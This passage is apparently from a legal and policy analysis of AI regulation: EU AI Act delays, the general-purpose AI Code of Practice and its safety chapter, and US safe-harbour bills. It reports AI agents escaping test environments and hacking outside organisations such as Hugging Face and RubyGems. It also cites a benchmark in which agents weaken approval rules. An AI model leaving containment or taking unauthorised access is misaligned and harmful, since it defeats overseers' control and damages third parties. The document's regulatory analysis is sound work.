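DIGITALEUROPE argued that compliance was "not realistically possible" without harmonised standards, guidance and working authorities. This is too strong as a statement of law, because standards are voluntary and the Act's requirements applied with or without them. A company can also check its hiring software for bias before a standard method has been agreed. Medical device makers have sold products under EU law for years with fewer than thirty cited standards, though they had plenty of official guidance and notified bodies to consult.

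The argument for postponement is stronger for systems that need outside assessment. A provider of facial recognition could not have avoided a notified body by describing its own methods, however good, and the EU was late in designating those bodies. Small firms also had a reasonable complaint, since they often cannot pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate" as large companies can. These points would have justified postponing some duties for some providers, but they are weak grounds for postponing all duties, including simple ones like keeping logs.

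The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and Niestadt reports that campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for it. Shortly before the proposal, civil society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of easing implementation but opposed parts of the package, such as ending the registration of some systems.

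The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so there is no official estimate of how the delay harms the people these systems judge. Some of that harm may last well beyond 2027. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start unless their design changes significantly. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules, even for new customers, until its provider significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider has until August 2030 to comply. AI providers change their products often, which limits the harm, but the exemption also gives them a reason to avoid significant improvements.

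When a standard is updated late, the old text usually continues to protect firms. Under the AI Act, as with radio equipment, the missing standards delayed the duty itself, so for a time firms did not need protection.

### Examples of what is and is not high-risk

The Act also has its own non-binding exemplars. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, three and a half months late. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

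The draft examples were late, though they still appeared before the first standard. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the late guidelines played a key role in the quick passage of the postponement, for which more than 110 European businesses had lobbied.

The examples help a firm decide whether the duties apply to it, but do not show how to fulfil them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft counts a system as a safety component of critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Tools that only inform or optimise, or that are used only for cybersecurity, do not count. Software that shuts a gas valve when the pressure becomes dangerous would probably be high-risk, while software that schedules pumps to save energy would not.

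A mistake here is more serious than a mistake about method, because a provider that wrongly concludes that its system is outside the rules may do nothing to comply. Suppose the scheduling tool later gains the ability to run the pumps by itself. If its provider reads the example by analogy, as Morse and Osofsky recommend, it will ask why the Commission excluded such tools. Presumably the Commission did so because their failure does not endanger anyone, which may no longer be true of this one. A provider that only matches labels will see the word "optimisation" and conclude that the tool is still excluded. The Commission says that its examples are not exhaustive, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) includes a section on reviewing and updating them.

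The guidelines give firms no legal protection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them, and Article 99 requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. In practice, a firm whose system closely matches a "not high-risk" example will feel fairly safe, much as a device maker does after following FDA guidance.

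A provider that thinks its Annex III system qualifies for one of the Act's exceptions, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, must document its assessment and register the system. The Commission proposed ending the registration requirement. After civil society groups and the data protection authorities objected, the legislators kept the requirement but removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the entry. Researchers will be able to see which exception a firm relies on, but only authorities can request its reasons.

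The original Act told the Commission to adopt a compulsory template for the plan that providers use to monitor their systems after sale. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, so that providers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. This seems sensible for fast-moving risks, since a firm that has to decide what to watch for may notice something that a standard form would miss. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish the guidance, which could leave providers of hiring software three months before their duties begin.

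## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which explains the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many kinds of task and underlie chatbots and AI agents. The experts published the Code on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after participants first met and more than two months after the legal deadline. By comparison, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC needed 24 months to draft EN 18031. The experts took comments from more than 1,400 stakeholders and could overrule them, whereas a standards committee has to reach consensus.

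Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright explain Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter explains Article 55.

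### Does following the Code bring a presumption of conformity?

As soon as the Code appeared, commentators disagreed about whether following it would bring a presumption of conformity. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, told companies that it would, and *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) made the same claim. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a commentary by lawyers, concluded that it would not.

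The lawyers were right that following a code of practice does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The next sentence of each article grants a presumption of conformity, but only to providers that comply with harmonised standards. The analysts probably took the phrase from that sentence and applied it to codes.

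In 2026, legislators clarified in a recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation also removed from Article 56(6) the option for the Commission to adopt a formal implementing act, a step CSET had assumed was mandatory, so a published assessment that the code is adequate is enough. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already endorsed the Code in this way by August 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more "legal certainty and trust" than other providers get, but no presumption of conformity.

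| How a provider shows compliance | Legal effect | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (none exists yet for these models) | Presumption of conformity on the duties the standard covers | The Commission must displace the presumption |
| Code of Practice | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance; commitments count when the Commission sets a fine | The provider must show that it follows the Code, and the Commission decides whether that is enough |
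| Its own methods | None | The provider must show that its methods are adequate |

Adherence to the Code is evidence of compliance and a mitigating factor in setting fines. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine, much as US law requires HHS to consider a hospital's recognised security practices. The Code is therefore a very weak safe harbour, and it gives no protection against private lawsuits.

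If the company whose worm escaped during testing had followed the Code, it would have to hand over its documents, and the Commission could answer that they did not adequately address containment. If it had instead followed a standard that carried a presumption of conformity, it could wait for the Commission to prove that the standard left out containment.

The Commission's practice is more generous to signatories than the law. When the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, invited providers to sign, the Commission said its enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code. This resembles HSE's assurance to British employers who follow its approved codes. If the AI Office checks only adherence, signatories get much of the benefit of a presumption of compliance, and a risk that the Code misses could go unexamined. It therefore matters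 a good deal whether the Code itself requires developers to look for risks that its drafters did not foresee.

### How the safety chapter resists becoming a checklist

The Safety and Security chapter first requires each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, the EU's version of a frontier AI framework. The Code defines "state of the art" as the leading edge of research, governance and technology, beyond existing best practice. A developer that copies its competitors' practices therefore doesn't meet the requirement, which becomes stricter as research advances even if the text stays the same. However, developers cannot be sure that they have reached the leading edge, and the AI Office must know the research well enough to tell when they haven't.

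The chapter also makes developers identify risks for themselves. They must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

As CSET explains, developers must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They must consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and the circumstances in which people will use it, such as how closely anyone supervises it. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen and use these to help choose tests.

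A camera maker can satisfy every clause of EN 18031 while ignoring a danger that the drafters overlooked, but a developer that ignores a discoverable systemic risk has failed to follow the Code, because one of the Code's measures is to look for such risks. Since the Code includes this residual duty, an official who checks only adherence still has to ask whether the developer met it.

Developers must also define, in advance and in measurable terms, the capability levels at which a risk would become unacceptable without stronger safeguards. At least one of these risk tiers must be one that the developer's models have not reached. When a new model passes the highest tier, the framework is out of date and the developer must replace it.

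For each model, the developer gives the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to proceed and documents how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, whereas the FDA must clear an infusion pump before it is sold, but the AI Office does receive a specific argument that it can challenge. If the report on a new model does not cover containment during tests, an official can notice the omission, but only by thinking of the issue independently.

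The duties to update are fairly demanding. Developers must run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release, and repeat the full assessment when the model or the reasons for accepting its risks change materially. They must also reassess their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, behaviour and conditions of use are unchanged or a more capable model will replace it within a month. They must review the framework at least once a year.

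The other exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks that are quick to run. The developer must also know of no difference that would increase the risk and foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. The model is then exempt from the six-month reassessment, and the developer need not give outside evaluators access to it or publish a summary of its report.

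This spares developers from repeating expensive work for a slightly smaller version of an existing model, but it depends on the developer's own comparison. Quick benchmarks measure abilities that somebody already thought of, so a model with an unexpected ability could be judged similar and go without the outside evaluators most likely to find it. An annual spot check of these claims by the AI Office would be a cheap precaution.

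### What a developer could still satisfy on paper

The Code's largest weakness is that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers contrasts this with US aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Suppose a developer defines its highest cyber tier as the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help. The tier is measurable and set before testing, as the Code requires, yet a model that could cripple a hospital but not shut down a grid unaided would pass. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words instead of numbers, which makes it easy to rate a risk as "low".

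The search for additional risks can be equally superficial. A developer could hold one meeting, list ten possible risks and conclude that none is systemic. Its records would look much like those of a developer that had searched carefully and found nothing.

A test can also address a named risk but provide little information about it. *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark by Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), puts AI agents in a simulated office. Each of its 157 scenarios opens with ordinary file edits, and most then introduce a risky request, such as one to weaken an approval rule. The benchmark counts a failure only if the agent leaves a file in an unsafe state that the researchers specified beforehand. Across nine models, the attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time overall, but 93.3% in scenarios based on the Code's loss-of-control category, where no model's rate was below 70%.

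The panel included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a careless edit in a simulated office is far from a loss of control. The result still shows why the choice of test matters. A developer that asks a model dangerous questions one at a time can report that it has evaluated loss of control, while missing behaviour that appears only when the model works through a series of tasks. The requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations should rule this out, but only if someone at the AI Office reads the methods and objects to inadequate ones.

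Measures about internal organisation are the easiest to satisfy with documents. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An organisation chart and an annual email about the whistleblower policy would be some evidence that it had done all this.

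The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these measures, suggests priorities for implementing them, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. The checklist will help a developer that is unsure what "risk assurance" involves. But, like ENISA's examples of evidence, it may improve little more than a firm's records. That risk is smaller than it would be for a list of dangers, because a company's basic lines of responsibility change more slowly than its models.

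Outsiders can do little to expose developers that comply only on paper. According to CSET, a developer has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if the model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and then only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Detection therefore falls mostly to the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

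### METR's sample framework

A developer that signs the Code has to write a safety and security framework, but the Code does not include a finished example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has produced a non-binding exemplar. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the point of view of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. METR placed the text in the public domain, so anyone may use it without permission or credit.

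The November 2025 version covers the whole cycle, from identifying risks and setting tiers to reporting on models, assigning responsibilities and updating the framework. A key marks which passages derive from the Code or a California law on frontier developers and which METR supplied, so readers can see which parts reflect a requirement and which suggest one way to meet it. For EN 18031, the Commission had to make a similar distinction after the committee had finished the standard.

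METR also leaves blanks. The imaginary developer promises to run lighter tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each further phase of training, and before new teams or new tools get access to the model. METR then adds a placeholder where the developer must justify these trigger points, so anyone who copies the text has to supply the reasoning or leave a visible gap.

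The sample tiers are more specific. In METR's August version, a model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of users who want its advanced cyber abilities and monitor for criminal use. The developer must also secure the model's parameters against most malicious attackers, and must do so before developing the model. For harmful manipulation, METR tells the developer to define a measurable tier.

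METR's disclaimers are unusually frank. In August it warned that the sample's mitigations might not be sufficient for their tiers and that the text might not fully adhere to the Code. In November it added that it did "not believe it is state-of-the-art" or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer that copied the sample would therefore have a framework that METR itself does not believe meets the Code's first requirement. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry wanted a similar warning in Approved Document B, but METR's is harder to ignore because it rejects the conclusion that a developer copying the sample would want to draw.

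The tiers have also become outdated. By late 2026, the strongest models had very probably passed the eight-hour cyber threshold, since agents had broken into real organisations. A developer with such models that still used this threshold as its only cyber tier would breach the Code, which requires a tier beyond its models' current capabilities. METR had anticipated this problem for biological and chemical weapons, noting that companies whose models had already reached its sample tier would need a second one. The Code's requirement limits the damage from outdated examples because it forces firms to notice that they are outdated.

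It is hard to establish whether any developer has borrowed from METR's sample. Developers need not acknowledge borrowing, and two frameworks that implement the same Code will share much of their structure and wording. Some similarities may also come from policies that companies had already published, which METR drew on. For example, OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, already called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, so the same requirement in a later framework is not a sign of copying from METR. Better evidence would be a sentence that appears in METR's sample and in a later company framework, but in neither the Code nor any earlier policy.

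### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with small companies that are unlikely to build a model with systemic risk. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on it.

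Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" with AI. The Commission lets providers sign the chapters separately, and xAI signed only the one on Safety and Security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that safety was not the hardest chapter for it to accept.

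Nearly all the leading Western developers thus signed the Code for a benefit well short of a presumption of conformity, which weakens the argument that firms will ignore a document without strong legal protection. They may have signed partly to avoid having to justify their own methods to the Commission. Signing is also weak evidence that firms changed their behaviour, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had their own frameworks. AI Frontiers considered the Code more ambitious than those, observing in July 2025 that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four of the Code's specified risks.

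### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These could matter a good deal, because an employee is better placed than an official to know that a provider is not following its framework. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

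The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler infers from them, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to meet all three chapters another way. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These questions are good for exposing checkbox safety because a developer cannot answer them fully by sending its policy and has to explain what it did when an evaluator found a problem.

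By then, an escape like the hypothetical one had occurred during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office sent formal requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Both companies had signed the Code, but the AI Office evidently did not consider this enough to resolve its questions.

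It is less clear that the law covers a model still in testing. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, which would leave out those a company uses internally. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Soares also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. If Gori's doubts prove justified, the Code's open-ended duty to identify risks cannot fill this gap in the Act.

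Soares also reports a suggestion by the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit that regulators check whether companies have kept their commitments under the Code, including reassessing risks after a serious incident and reporting cyber incidents. Such checks are worth doing, since the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

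The Commission's public tone has hardened. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their house in order and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model so far, so developers have little basis for estimating the consequences of following the Code only on paper.

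### How the Code will change

Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revision of the Code, particularly as standards emerge. The Commission expects a review at least every two years, so the first is due by the summer of 2027. If a new version then took as long to write as the original, it would appear in spring 2028, almost three years after the original. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission can endorse a new version without an implementing act. The amended article also requires the Commission to monitor regularly whether the Code is achieving its objectives. However, it sets out no procedure for withdrawing a favourable assessment, so the Commission has no quick way to restrict the Code, as it does for a harmonised standard.

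The interpretation of the Code can change faster than its text. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and the report on Commitment 8 shows that the Commission can publish detailed advice between revisions. But in seeking consistency, the developers on the taskforce could settle on an undemanding shared interpretation of "state-of-the-art", and the AI Office would then find it awkward to ask one of them for more.

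Within 34 days of the final Code's release, METR had a version of its sample based on it, and in November it had another that took account of the California law. Even quick revisions do not update the copies that companies have already made, but the Code's annual review should prompt those companies to check the sample again.

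## US attempts to protect AI developers who meet a standard

American legislators have offered AI developers much stronger protection than the EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories, but have withdrawn most of it. A California bill that began with a near-complete defence for certified models became a law that only lets a court consider an audit. An Illinois bill would have shielded developers from liability for most catastrophes, but it stalled. Colorado replaced the law that contained its protections. Texas has kept its defence, but nobody appears to have used it.

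### California: from a defence to a piece of evidence

In March 2025, the California state senator Jerry McNerney amended his Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) to propose a scheme for certifying AI. The state's Attorney General would designate private certifiers, which later versions of the bill called independent verification organisations (IVOs). If a certified model or application injured someone or damaged property, its developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

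As designed, the scheme handled update lag better than EU product law does. Each certifier would write its own standards and could change them without going back to the legislature. It would have to decide in advance how large a change to a model would require a new certificate. The Attorney General could also revoke a certifier's designation if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill for this reason, arguing that nobody can forecast what AI will be able to do and that independent experts could keep the requirements up to date.

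Legislative staff objected to the defence in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's first hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). They warned that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks, which would produce a "check-the-box" approach to safety. They gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

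The warning about developers is slightly overstated, because a developer that fell behind its certifier's requirements could lose its certificate and therefore the defence. But that incentive depends on the certifier noticing such lapses. Heartland, for example, passed its payment-card assessment while intruders were already in its network. The staff's point about the company running the vehicles is harder to answer, since that company had no certificate of its own to lose.

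The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had followed a certifier's standards if they were good, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of bad standards. Three advocacy groups added that a developer would stay protected even while its certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

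More surprisingly, industry groups opposed a bill that would have protected their members from most lawsuits. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and feared that the new certifiers would exclude industry. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care". Baker and Raskolnikov's account of why large companies lobby for clarity fits this reaction fairly well, because a defence is less useful to a company that cannot tell how to qualify for it.

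### A presumption that would have done little

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Other companies using the model lost their protection altogether. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none.

The new wording was much weaker than it sounds. California law distinguishes presumptions that shift the burden of proof from those that disappear once the other side produces contrary evidence. The amended bill seems to describe the second kind, because a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A negligence plaintiff has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would rarely have changed the outcome. In the earlier arithmetic, *q*, the share of otherwise successful cases in which the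 plaintiff overcomes the presumption, would have been close to 1. The developer would have kept nearly all its reason to fix an unlisted risk, but the certificate would have given a laggard almost no reason to adopt the listed measures.

A presumption of care would also not have protected a developer against a claim that its product was defective, because the manufacturer's care is usually irrelevant to such a claim. The original defence covered these claims too.

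The bill next went to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, which examines costs. Its staff wrote in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have, and might make court proceedings more complex. If they were right about the added complexity, the harbour would have increased the cost of litigation while protecting developers very little. The committee held the bill back in May 2025.

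McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption, proposing instead a state commission that would designate the certifiers and compare their standards. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, compared the certifiers to the body that sets US accounting standards and to the LEED scheme for green buildings. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered legal protection, now objected that it lacked "clear incentives". Both objections can be sincere, since a company may dislike a certification scheme and still want something in return for joining it.

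### "Relevant to, but not conclusive of"

By June 2026 the plan was for the proposed commission itself to write two levels of standard, one for complying with state law and one for going substantially further. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory guidance or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". This was a good question because builders at Grenfell had treated an optional document as the law.

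Amendments agreed for a hearing on 1 July partly addressed the Chamber's objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records a new clause under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. In 2025, the Consumer Attorneys had said that courts could already treat audits in much this way. TechNet and the Chamber were still registered opponents at this stage, but the Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups were not.

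In August, staff estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the bill analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). McNerney's amendments later that month removed the commission and gave its remaining tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

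| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence, except to intentional misconduct | Developers and companies using the model |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developers |
| January 2026 | None stated | Nobody |
| July 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | Either side |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | Either side |

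In less than eighteen months, the bill went from a strong safe harbour to the treatment that courts ordinarily give customs and guidance. The clause still makes it somewhat harder for a judge to keep an audit from the jury, as a judge did with FDA clearance in the case about C. R. Bard's surgical mesh. It can also help the injured person, for example if the auditor warned about the problem and the developer did nothing. Under the law, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, so a developer does not breach a duty merely by ignoring the scheme.

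### What the agency has to keep up to date

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs. The agency must then review those criteria "regularly" and revise them to reflect new technology and emerging best practice. The June 2026 version had required a review at least once a year. The Assembly committee changed this so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing a growing number of standards. The looser wording stayed, although this reasonable concern became less relevant once the commission was gone and the agency had only the IVO criteria to maintain.

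The missing deadline matters less here than it would for a list of safeguards, because criteria for an auditor's competence and independence go out of date slowly. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, which can change without any revision by the state. An IVO must report on them every year, starting at least twelve months after its designation, and outsiders could use these reports to see which auditors still use old tests. However, the agency may well not designate the first IVOs until 2028, which would delay the first reports until 2029.

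The law also dropped a useful safeguard from its 2025 version, which would have let the Attorney General end a certifier's designation because its methods were obsolete. The final grounds that the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence, but they don't list outdated methods separately. The agency could probably treat an auditor that relies on obsolete tests as incompetent, but it would have to make that argument.

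Two other features limit what an audit can prove. First, the law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A frontier developer's main duty under California law, imposed by SB 53 in 2025, is to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor could find the controls excellent even if the framework ignored an important danger. Second, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

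Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. After California dropped the legal reward, Fathom argued that verified companies would still gain an advantage over their competitors. This is plausible for companies that sell to cautious institutions. In Ohio, where HB 628 would create a similar scheme, a witness told legislators that schools and health-care purchasers might prefer vendors with an IVO's mark, according to a Citizen Portal summary. She also pointed to a draft provision that would give developers who complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court. The presumption that California dropped may therefore return elsewhere, and its effect will depend largely on what evidence is enough to rebut it.

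### Illinois and the $1 billion threshold

The shield in the Illinois bill, SB 3444, covered only "critical harms", which *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. These included cases in which AI helped somebody create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The text on the Illinois General Assembly website applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

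The bill protected a developer only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The publication condition was easy to meet, because the developer wrote the protocol itself and, according to Munis, the bill contained no way to enforce it. Normally, someone other than the protected firm writes or at least approves the standard for a safe harbour.

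The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have offered an even easier route. According to its synopsis, the bill treats a developer as having met the publication requirements if it agrees to be bound by safety and security requirements adopted by the European Union. A company that sells its models in Europe must obey the AI Act anyway, so this condition would have required almost no extra work. Oddly, following the EU's rules for these models would have helped protect a developer in Illinois, though it gives no protection from private lawsuits in Europe. An agreement with a US federal agency could also have qualified.

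Because of the threshold, a developer could also have faced lower expected damages for a larger disaster. Suppose a model's mistake causes $900 million of property damage and injures nobody, and the victims have a 50% chance of proving negligence. The developer's expected damages are $450 million. If the damage is $1.1 billion instead, the bill applies and the victims must prove recklessness. If they have only a 5% chance of doing so, expected damages fall to $55 million.

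There is a reasonable case for treating catastrophes differently, because damages beyond what even a large company could pay add nothing to its incentives. People who make this argument usually conclude that developers should carry insurance or face inspection beforehand. The argument does not support removing liability for damages that developers could pay.

In April 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers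 to publish safety and child-protection plans, created an incident-reporting system and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

The academics whom Munis interviewed agreed with Anthropic about the shield. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, so he is not neutral, but the arithmetic above supports his objection.

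OpenAI later disavowed the shield. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Committee on Assignments, where Illinois bills go when they miss a deadline. Meanwhile, the legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported SB 315 within about six weeks of Munis's article, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider the shield essential.

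### Texas keeps a defence and Colorado drops its protections

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

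Under the law, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including user feedback and adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, which adapts its AI Risk Management Framework to such systems, or with another recognised framework. Lawyers often describe the defence as covering companies that substantially comply with NIST's general framework, but it is a little narrower, because a company that merely filed the right documents would still have to show that it had found a problem.

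This is a better design than a certificate that protects a developer whatever it later learns. Because the law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, Texas also does not have to amend the law after each revision. But NIST may be slow to revise the profile. The July 2024 version lists twelve risks, including dangerous content and information security, and has no separate entry for an AI agent that breaks out of a test. The framework behind the profile asks organisations to identify risks in the setting where they use a system. A company that took this seriously would look beyond the twelve, but the word "substantially" leaves room for companies that do not.

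No defendant appears to have relied on the Texas defence so far. The law is less than a year old, and a company that fixes the problem within 60 days has no case to defend. More fundamentally, most of the prohibitions require intent, so a developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous ability that nobody wanted has probably not violated the Act and does not need the defence. The defence applies only to the attorney general's cases under the Act, so it does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

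Colorado's 2024 law imposed a much broader duty. Developers of AI used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and companies using those systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. A company that did what the law specifically required, such as supplying documentation, was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless shown otherwise. A company that found and corrected a violation had an affirmative defence if it otherwise complied with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

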